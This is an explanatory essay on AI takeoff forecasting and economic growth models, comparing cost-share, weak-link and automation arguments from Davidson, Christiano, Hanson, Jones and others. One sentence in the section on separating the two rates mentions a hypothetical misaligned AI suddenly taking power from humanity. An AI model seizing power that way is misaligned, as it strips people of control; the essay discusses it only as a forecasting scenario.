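# Whether a model of economic growth can separate the pace of AI progress from the pace of economy-wide change

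## The two rates of change and how a growth model represents them

A growth model is a small set of equations that relates what an economy produces to the people, machines and technology that produce it. Economists built such models to explain, among other things, why rich countries have grown at a fairly steady rate since the Industrial Revolution. More recently, economists and AI forecasters have used the same equations to ask what would happen if machines could do most of the work people now do, including research.

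Growth models can also help check whether a forecast is consistent. Someone may expect AI systems to improve very quickly over the next few years but jobs, prices and national income to change at roughly their usual pace. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe from AI think this way, expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do virtually all the mental work a person can) within a few years but expecting it to transform the world only slowly. A growth model can help show whether these two expectations are compatible, though the forecast may still turn out to be wrong.

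### Measures of AI progress

The pace of AI progress means how fast the abilities of the best AI systems improve. It does not include how many people use those systems or how much revenue they generate.

The simplest measure of AI progress is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers record the share a system solves. Once the best systems solve nearly every problem, the score stops rising even if the systems are still improving. A capability index deals with this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale, but its units are arbitrary, and a rise of ten points doesn't translate directly into money. A time horizon instead measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

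All of these test particular systems on particular problems. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which studies how quickly AI might go from useful to dominant, required a measure of what all AI systems can do across all mental work. Davidson knew of no straightforward way to measure this, so he defined some theoretical quantities instead. One is the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work to the AI would be profitable and would take less than a year if an organisation made it a priority. A stricter version also requires enough computing power to run the AI at the scale needed to replace workers. An AI system might be able to do half of all cognitive tasks while the available chips could run only one copy of it. Davidson's main measure is the time from AI that could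 automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Because tasks are weighted by wages, this is not purely a measure of ability, but fixing the weights at 2020 values prevents it from changing whenever the economy does.

### Output and doubling times

Output is the value of the goods and services that people produce in a year: gross domestic product (GDP) for a country, gross world product (GWP) for the world. Its growth rate, g, is the yearly percentage change after removing inflation. For fast growth it helps to convert the rate into a doubling time:

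doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 2.4% a year, output takes about 29 years to double. Doubling in 4 years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, a rate that doubles output every 35 years. Over a longer period, growth was much less steady. Using David Roodman's data on world output, Davidson's report finds that the doubling time fell from 223 years in 1820 to 83 years in 1870, 33 years in 1913 and 19 years in 2019.

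Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from a small to a dominant influence on the world. AI's abilities can grow quickly during a takeoff without output doing the same, so Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". One of his measures of impact takeoff is the time the world economy would take to go from 5% annual growth, which doubles output every 14 years, to 20%, which doubles it in just under 4. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also defines slow takeoff by output, comparing successive doubling times.

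### A small growth model

The usual starting point is one equation for output:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is technology, the know-how that lets the same people and machines produce more. F is whatever rule combines capital and labour. People save part of each year's output and turn it into new capital, so K can grow along with Y, but labour grows only with the population. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, traces much of modern growth to this difference. As capital accumulates, labour becomes the scarcer input and limits output, so sustained growth has required technology that makes labour more productive, by about 2% a year in rich countries.

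Technology comes from research, which needs an equation of its own:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

R is research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a research team of constant size would keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is 1, the growth rate the same team can produce halves each time technology doubles. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use values from earlier work on research productivity that amount to a β of 3, so after technology doubles, the same effort yields an eighth of the growth. Keeping technology growing at 1% a year then requires research effort to grow at about 3% a year.

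Capital and labour are crude categories for thinking about AI, which takes over some parts of a job and leaves others. Jones and Tonetti instead divide production into tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The automation share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. When a firm first automates a task, machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity at the task then grows at the machines' rate, which in Jones and Tonetti's accounts of several US sectors is at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the rate for people. They put f for US private business as a whole at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Both figures are uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, and they call the measurement "heroic".

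The model must also specify how the tasks combine, which depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. For left and right shoes σ is 0, because a person with ten left shoes and four right shoes has four pairs, and more left shoes will not help. For two brands of the same shoe σ is infinite, because a pair of one does just as well as a pair of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, and economists call necessary tasks that improve slowly "weak links". When σ is above 1, enough of one input can raise output without limit even if the other stays fixed.

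Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3 and check their historical results at 0.1 and 0.5. A low σ between tasks is compatible with machines being perfect substitutes for people within a task. A machine that makes left shoes as well as a shoemaker can replace the shoemaker at that task, but customers will need just as many right shoes as before.

### The cost-share rule

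For small changes, we can skip most of this machinery and estimate the growth that a better input adds by multiplying its share of costs by its rate of improvement. Suppose producers spend 2 cents of every dollar on an input. If it becomes 1% better, they can get the same service from it for 1% less, which saves 0.02 cents on the dollar, and they can use the saving to produce 0.02% more.

If an AI input that accounts for 2% of costs improves by 50% a year, it adds 0.02 × 50%, or about 1 percentage point, to annual economic growth. An economy that was growing at 2% would grow at 3%, and would double in 23 years instead of 35. The input would double in quality every 1.7 years. So very fast AI progress is consistent with fairly gradual economic change, at least while the input's share of costs stays small.

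The rule is a version of Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies it to AI by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Using the estimates then available, the working-paper version puts the rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs together) at no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The result depends on the estimates used. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much.

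The weight in this rule is the share of costs, which is easily confused with the share of tasks but can be far from it. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, but capital received only 42% of income, up from 35% in 1950.

AI's share of costs can also change as its improvements accumulate. An input that improves by 50% a year is about 58 times better after ten years. If σ is below 1, the input's share of costs tends to shrink as it gets cheaper, and so does its contribution to growth; if σ is above 1, the share grows. The share can also grow because AI spreads to more tasks. If AI reached 20% of costs while still improving by 50% a year, it would add 10 percentage points of growth, and change would no longer be gradual. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about how this share will change.

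### Intelligence explosions and growth explosions

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then produces better AI systems.

The research equation shows what the loop needs. Let S, the quality of AI software, take the place of A, and suppose that AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software then means proportionally more research effort, so R rises in step with S:

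growth rate of S = constant × S^(1−β)

If β is below 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress explodes. If β is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If β is above 1, progress slows even though machines do all the research. Whether full automation of AI research leads to an explosion therefore depends on how fast new software ideas get harder to find, and β for software may differ from β for the whole economy. The equation makes an explosion more likely by assuming that extra AI researchers are fully useful even with a fixed stock of computers. But research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow the feedback loop.

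A growth explosion, by contrast, is growth in output at a rate that keeps rising. It does not require AI to do any AI research. Trammell and Korinek consider the case in which machines become perfect substitutes for workers throughout production. Machines can then build more machines without human labor, so output grows exponentially even with fixed technology, and it grows quickly if each machine can build many others in a year. If the technology for building machines also improves, the growth rate rises. In their review, automating research while people still do the production has less certain effects and may not produce a radical acceleration.

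Growth can be very fast without being explosive in this sense. Trammell and Korinek add land to the model as an input in fixed supply and give it 5% of output. Full automation of labour then raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. Because capital accumulates out of past output, the long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − capital's share). With technology growing at 1% a year, output growth rises from about 1.5% a year to 20% and stays there, so output doubles in under four years each time.

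The two explosions can also come at different times. In the fast-takeoff view that Cotra describes, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months, and physical technology hardly changes until that is over. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine two feedback loops in one model. In the technological loop, better technology makes research more productive, which improves technology again. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth explodes in their model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

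### What it means to separate the two rates

The claim that a growth model can separate AI progress from economic change may mean only that the model has a variable for each. The equations above do have separate variables, S for AI software and Y for output.

A stronger claim is that the two variables can move at different speeds. The cost-share example shows this, and computing offers a historical case. Jones points out that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Davidson's report describes how either variable could move faster. Regulations and other obstacles that ease only over decades could slow the economic impact of a fast takeoff in abilities. But the delay before firms adopt AI might also shrink as AI improves, and the impact would then grow faster than the abilities did.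 In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system suddenly takes power from humanity.

For a forecaster, the most important claim is that data on one variable leave the other uncertain. A difference in speed does not establish this. If everyone knew that AI accounted for 2% of costs and would keep that share, a measurement of AI progress would fix AI's contribution to growth almost exactly, even if the first rate were 50% and the second 1%. Evidence about AI leaves output uncertain only to the extent that the quantities linking them (the cost share, σ, β and the future path of f) are uncertain. This sense of "separate" is the hardest of the three to establish, and the following sections test them all.

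Past data may not be enough to determine some of those numbers. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to US automation since 1950 and then run it forward under different assumptions about the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them. If machines take over every task within a finite time, growth explodes. They can't tell from the historical record which outcome to expect, so they run both, along with a case in which the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Forecasters also can't infer much from ordinary GDP growth about how capable the best AI systems are, because, as Davidson warns, economic signs may appear only long after AI systems have acquired dangerous abilities.

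## The view that AI and the whole economy speed up together

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Paul Christiano expect AI to transform the economy as it improves, so the economic signs of powerful AI would come earlier than Davidson fears. If they are right, forecasters can use economic output as a rough gauge of how far AI has advanced. Hanson bases his argument on how earlier economic revolutions spread, and Christiano bases his on what people would do with AI that is very good but not yet overwhelming.

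### Growth as a sequence of faster modes

World economic growth has sped up greatly before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) found that a series for world output covering two million years is fitted well by three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and it grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before.

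If this pattern continues, the industrial mode will end after output has grown by a factor of a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) put the current doubling time at 15 years and the age of the current mode at about a century. At that rate, eight doublings take 120 years, so the industrial mode would be close to its end. If the next mode is a hundred times faster, output will double about every 55 days.

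In 1998 Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years, and by 2008 he expected a week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most. He describes the evidence as weak, and with three modes he has only two transitions to extrapolate from. For most of the two million years, the curve also depends heavily on guesses about how many people were alive. Hanson explains in an earlier version of the paper that the economist Brad De Long built the series by joining standard output figures to older population figures. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds in *A note on historical economic growth* that growth may have accelerated continuously, with no separate modes.

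### Why Hanson expects the gains to spread

A new growth mode could benefit nearly everyone or mainly the first project to reach it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this in 2008. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself over "weeks or hours" until it was far ahead of everything else. Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

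Hanson asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thinks an investor should be very doubtful, because sets of tools often improve each other but usually not for long. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

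Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and email. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have made much difference. He argues that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

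Engelbart is only one case, and people made all the improvements. Yudkowsky replied that an AI project's output could feed back into the AI much faster. But Hanson also lists more general conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when the leader can easily seize and defend something valuable. It is smaller when rivals can copy the leader and when firms need each other's products. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out all its competitors, but the gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated. Hanson attributes this difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because of shared standards.

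These conditions also determine whether output is a good measure of AI progress. If ideas leak and firms trade, AI improvements soon show up in many companies' sales. UberTool, by contrast, would have almost no effect on output until it was ready to take over.

Hanson denies that one project would get most of the gains, but he doesn't deny that change could be fast. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting gradual change, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. That fits his account of how technology develops, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction of slow change, even though an economy that doubles every month would be changing extremely fast.

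### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He calls this slow takeoff, though it requires average growth of 19% a year for four years.

The name "slow takeoff" has caused confusion, because it describes a scenario in which AI has a large impact sooner, with weaker AI transforming the economy before the strongest AI arrives. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people hear "slow" and think of longer timelines, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" in place of "slow" and "fast".

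Christiano put about a 30% chance on his claim being wrong, with a one-year doubling and no four-year doubling before it. He later raised this to between 40% and 50%, but put almost all of that probability on cases close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to something like a sudden jump from an ordinary economy to a transformed one.

### The three premises

Christiano assumes that people will build weaker AI before extremely powerful AI, that the weaker AI will already be very useful, and that people will deploy it because it is profitable. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay's arguments in an online discussion, which makes it easier to see how much of the case depends on each assumption.

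Few people would dispute that weaker AI will come before stronger AI, but it is harder to say how long before. Christiano expects AI's contribution in any field to rise gradually until it matches people's. From then on, he would estimate the speed of takeoff from how long AI takes to double its impact, which he guesses is about a year. He argues that it would be strange for AI to overtake people only once its abilities were doubling every ten seconds, because it would have overtaken them earlier, when it was improving about as fast as they were.

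Even gradual progress could leave little time, though. Christiano also describes AI research accelerating so that successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3. However long that pattern continues, the doublings take less than 24 months in total. So for output to complete a four-year doubling first, much of that doubling must happen before AI research has sped up this much. That requires the weaker systems to be worth a lot of money already.

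The best-known reason to doubt that AI slightly below human level would be useful is a comparison with chimpanzees. Their brains are similar to ours, but they have far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. If AI slightly below human level were like a chimpanzee, it would be almost useless, and economic output would give little warning of what was coming. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies will design every generation of AI to be as useful as possible. This is a good reason not to rely on the analogy, but it doesn't establish how much money weaker AI would make. Christiano also calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the historical pattern in which a cruder version of a technology has a somewhat smaller effect.

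In 2021 he suggested that the value of Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, might quickly reach something below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky thought it could just as well stagnate or leap ahead. But a steady rise in one product's value would not show that world output will rise early enough. Starting from $10 million, annual doubling takes 20 years to reach $10 trillion, and for most of that time the product's value would be too small to notice in world output.

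The third premise depends on the profit motive. Christiano argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. He expects investors to foresee this and to have put trillions of dollars into AI and its hardware by the time AI is close to that level. Competitors would have made most of the cheap improvements by then, so a small team would find it hard to jump ahead.

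Yudkowsky objects that regulation would keep much of this AI out of use. Christiano replies that useful AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines, and that it is unlikely every country would refuse to build them. He adds that AI adoption could matter even if it were narrow. In 2021 he estimated that Google made up about 1% of the US economy and imagined that it and its peers might grow to 10–20%.

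Christiano qualifies this premise more clearly than the other two. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day change their minds. He also says that a jump in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. The argument therefore depends on spending and adoption, as well as AI itself, growing fairly steadily.

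### Historical precedents

If output had never accelerated as sharply as a fast takeoff requires, that would be some reason to expect a slow one. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such accelerations in estimates of gross world product, most of them De Long's. It checked whether output had ever doubled in n years without first completing a doubling in 4n years or less.

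The researchers found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, and no earlier doubling seems to have taken 24,000 years or less. Records from before 10,000 BC are sparse, but AI Impacts estimates that output would have taken about 45,000 years to double at its earlier growth rate. The second case coincides with the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC.

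The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. This is consistent with Hanson's growth modes, where his fit suggests that farming substituted for hunting while industry complemented farming, which made the transition to industry smoother. The two results are not independent, because Hanson and AI Impacts both used De Long's series.

Christiano had meant his threshold to be faster than any plausible precedent, and he accepted that he had been wrong. He suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look less abrupt. He may be right, but the best available figures give two precedents for a fast takeoff in output, so one would not be completely new. The figures are less useful for estimating how likely one is, because gaps of a thousand years or more between data points could hide a slower acceleration.

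### People plus AI

Christiano's definition can also give surprising results when AI grows perfectly smoothly. Suppose people produce 1 unit of output every year and AI produces a, which multiplies by g each year. People and AI are perfect substitutes, so we can just add the two:

output = 1 + a

A year later, output is 1 + ga. The first one-year doubling therefore starts when

1 + ga = 2(1 + a), or a = 1/(g − 2)

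If g is 2 or less, output never doubles within a year, though at g = 2 its yearly growth approaches a doubling. For larger values of g, we can find the value of a at the start of the first one-year doubling and then work backwards. Growth is always accelerating in this example, so the fastest earlier four-year interval is the one immediately before that doubling.

| Yearly multiplication of AI output (g) | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output in each of the four years before | Total growth over those four years | Christiano's definition |
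|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 2.9-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 1.98-fold | Fast, just barely |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0.2%, 1%, 5%, 25% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in every row. But at g = 2.5, total output has almost tripled before the first one-year doubling starts, while at g = 5 it has grown by only a third. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is just below g = 3, or about 3.2 if people's own output also grows by 3% a year. A fast takeoff in output is therefore not evidence that AI improved suddenly.

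Christiano uses the g = 3 case, which helps explain why his probabilities changed. In 2021 he guessed that AI's impact would take a year to double, which makes g equal to 2 and takeoff comfortably slow. He later estimated that the output of AGI-like systems was already growing more than threefold a year, which is close to the boundary or beyond it.

He still expected some things to slow takeoff. The most important is that people and AI may produce more together than they would separately. AI would then raise output earlier, while people were still doing the parts it couldn't. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. The same dependence on people could hold growth back for much longer if some necessary tasks remain weak links.

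Hanson's forecast is a more extreme version of the example. If the new mode doubles every month, g is 2^12, or 4,096. When output starts its first one-year doubling, the new mode is still less than a thousandth of the economy, and total output has hardly changed. By Christiano's definition this is a very fast takeoff, even if thousands of firms share the gains. So a general speed-up can come with very little warning in the output figures, unless the new mode complements the old one, as Hanson thinks industry complemented farming.

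### What the view implies for short timelines

If takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, anyone who expects extremely powerful AI soon should also expect a four-year doubling of world output to begin years earlier. Suppose such AI causes world output to double during 2031. A complete four-year doubling must then have started by January 2027. If output instead doubled during 2029, the four years would have had to start by January 2025.

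On this view, if very powerful AI is near, output should already be accelerating or be about to. Someone confident in slow takeoff should therefore treat ordinary growth figures as evidence that such AI is still some way off. But the same figures can also count against slow takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expects very powerful AI soon, agrees that this expectation is in tension with slow takeoff, and he mostly gives up slow takeoff. Christiano likewise said in 2021 that his own prediction would have been wrong if AI had completely transformed the world by 2025.

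The growth figures in the table show how much warning a forecaster might get. Close to the boundary, at g = 3, AI adds only 2% to output in the first of the four years and 7% in the second. Ordinary year-to-year variation could hide the 2%, and official statistics take time to appear. Growth becomes unmistakable only in the last two years. Even in a world close to slow takeoff, normal growth this year is therefore weak evidence about what will happen four years from now, though it does make it unlikely that output will double next year.

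Christiano also offered Yudkowsky a weaker test, that GWP will grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely but worried that it might come too late to help much.

### Ability and deployment

The main objection to using output as a gauge is that Christiano's definition mixes AI's abilities with its deployment. In the people-plus-AI example, a is the value of what AI produces, which depends on both how good AI is and how much people use it. Suppose the value of each hour of AI work doubles every year. If use grows 1.25-fold a year, a grows 2.5-fold and takeoff is slow, but if use grows 2.5-fold a year, a grows 5-fold and takeoff is fast. AI improves at the same rate in both cases, but a forecaster who saw only the output figures could wrongly conclude that it had improved much faster in the second.

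Davidson's distinction between capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff avoids this problem. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he asks whether human-level AI will arrive suddenly or whether nearly as capable AI will exist many years earlier. Researchers could answer that by testing AI systems, even if regulators had kept all of them off the market.

Christiano would say that the mixture is partly deliberate. He chose output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages, and because an AI that nobody can profit from has probably not changed the world much yet. This defence is reasonable when firms can adopt AI freely. When they can't, the obstacles to adoption may keep output low while the AI in company laboratories improves.

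Christiano also expects that takeoff may be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how they value AI research. Much of the value of this research comes from the better systems it leads to later, and he would prefer to count it at its full expected future value. By that measure he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely, but GDP statisticians don't count research that way.

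## The view that AI advances fast while the economy follows slowly

Christiano expects output to rise early because people will profit from each generation of AI as it arrives. Many economists agree that AI will keep improving quickly, but they expect output to grow at close to its usual pace for a decade or more. They rely on two mechanisms, weak links and adoption lags, which are easy to confuse because either can make output grow more slowly than AI improves.

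Weak links are a limit in the structure of production, because slow tasks hold total output back however good AI becomes at others. An adoption lag is the years-long delay while firms buy a new technology, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it.

If AI stopped improving tomorrow and adoption lags were holding output back, output would keep rising for years as firms caught up with existing AI systems. If weak links were holding it back instead, catching up would add much less. If every firm adopted the best AI overnight, the lags would disappear but the weak links would remain.

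### Weak links in the production function

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its O-rings, which are rubber seals, too brittle to work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by an editor of the journal that published it, explains that the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of economic development. In that model, as in the shuttle, one bad component can ruin the value of all the others, however good they are.

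Economists often represent weak links with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [(1 − s) × N^((σ−1)/σ) + s × M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

M is the output of the tasks that AI does, N is the output of all the other tasks, and s is the share of costs that goes to AI's tasks at the start. Y, M and N all start at 1. When σ is 0.5, the equation becomes much simpler:

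Y = 1 / ((1 − s)/N + s/M)

Suppose AI does tasks that account for 20% of costs and gets ten times better at them every year, while everything else stays the same. After one year M is 10, so output is 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or 1.22. The table continues the calculation and compares it with σ = 1, where the equation becomes Y = N^(1−s) × M^s.

| Year | AI's output at its tasks | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Growth that year | AI's share of costs | Total output, σ = 1 | Growth that year |
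|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | 20% | 1 | |
| 1 | 10 | 1.220 | 22% | 2.4% | 1.58 | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.247 | 2.2% | 0.25% | 2.51 | 58% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.250 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 3.98 | 58% |

With σ at 0.5, output approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, and gets most of the way there in the first year. By the third year, AI's tasks are so cheap that they make up only 0.02% of costs, and further improvements barely raise output. With σ at 1 and the same rate of AI improvement, AI's share of costs stays at 20% and output grows by 58% every year without limit.

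This is the clearest example of a growth model separating AI progress from economic growth. In the second year, with σ at 0.5, a forecaster could misjudge AI's abilities by a factor of ten and still predict output to within about 2%. But the forecaster would need to know σ and that AI wasn't taking on any new tasks.

### Converting more tasks

Output can rise past the ceiling if AI takes over more tasks from people. Suppose AI is already so good at its tasks that output has reached the ceiling, and over ten years those tasks grow from 20% to 50% of costs, measured at the original prices. The ceiling rises from 1.25 to 2, so output grows by about 4.8% a year. Making AI even better at the tasks it already does would add nothing, so the economy's pace depends on how quickly tasks move from people to AI.

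The 4.8% figure is based on the assumption that people contribute nothing once AI takes over their tasks. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output at each of those tasks would also rise 1.6-fold over the decade, and total output would grow by about 9.9% a year. The true figure would probably lie between the two, because a translator, for example, would need time to retrain as an electrician.

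Growth also comes late in this process. If AI's share rose from 50% to 80% in the following decade, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 5, which is growth of 9.6% a year. Going from 80% to 95% in the next decade would raise it to 20, or 15% a year, even though AI would be taking over only half as many tasks. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find a similar pattern in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), where they assume that full automation would eventually multiply world output by 100. The more strongly tasks depend on one another in their model, the more of the growth comes near the end.

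Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. They still think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Weak links are therefore a better argument for a late acceleration than for no acceleration, unless people always do some of the necessary tasks.

### How much infinite software would add

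Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process more than 200 years old. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, machines take over tasks at a rate set outside the model, and bottlenecks in the remaining tasks can limit growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones also note that growth could explode if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the research behind it.

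Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. The answer is the ceiling from the worked example, for any value of σ below 1:

ceiling = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%, a figure Jones also uses in his talks. Jones and Tonetti then apply the formula to cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is a third.

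| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs | Gain in GDP, σ = 0.3 | Gain in GDP, σ = 0.5 | Gain in GDP, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Worked example | 20% | 10% | 25% | 95% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist also gives 19% but describes it as the result of replacing half of all inputs, when the calculation replaces half of labour.)

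These gains happen only once, but they can raise growth substantially while they last. If AI took over all cognitive work within ten years and σ were 0.5, the 50% gain would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, roughly tripling the usual US rate for a decade.

The calculation also leaves out three effects that could make the gains bigger. One is that if AI could write unlimited software for free, people would use some of it to automate other tasks. This would raise s, because the 2% covers only the tasks that software already does.

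Another omission is what happens to the people AI replaces. In the cognitive-work example, a third of the economy's inputs would be freed for the remaining tasks. If they were equally productive there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 78% instead of 19%. Jones and Tonetti allow for this in their account of past automation, where labour productivity rises because the same number of workers concentrates on fewer tasks. The 19% figure assumes that displaced workers produce nothing, which is too pessimistic, though it would be optimistic to expect every programmer to become a good nurse or builder.

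The third omission is research, which AI could speed up. Jones and Tonetti include it in the simulations described below.

### Evidence that tasks depend on one another

Much depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. They cite a review of many estimates that favours a mean of 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, along with more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to price changes by automating more tasks.

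They find further support in the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Since 2000 it has fallen to about 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously and computers are everywhere. If σ were above 1, the share should have grown as computing got cheaper.

This is good evidence that ordinary computing has behaved like the σ = 0.5 columns in the worked example, but weaker evidence about AI. Computing's share of income rose while firms were finding many new uses for computers, and it fell when prices dropped faster than new uses appeared. If AI could learn nearly any job, firms might keep finding new uses for it for much longer, and its share of income could keep rising even with a low σ.

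### Automation since 1950

If weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think, machines that improve only at a fixed set of tasks should produce little long-run growth. They check this against the history of the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, as well as agriculture and four other industries.

Their accounting divides growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

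The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity across the board. Official data supply TFP growth and capital's share, but nobody directly measures how fast machines improve at each task. Jones and Tonetti work it out in steps:

1. They start with labour-augmenting productivity, which is roughly output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income. It grew by 2.3% a year.
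2. They estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, using the answers from ChatGPT.
3. When people concentrate on fewer tasks, output per worker rises even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3, this effect is 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year.
4. Subtracting it leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year. Practically all TFP growth, which averaged 1.2% a year, must then have come from machines improving faster than people.
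5. Capital's share averaged 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster.

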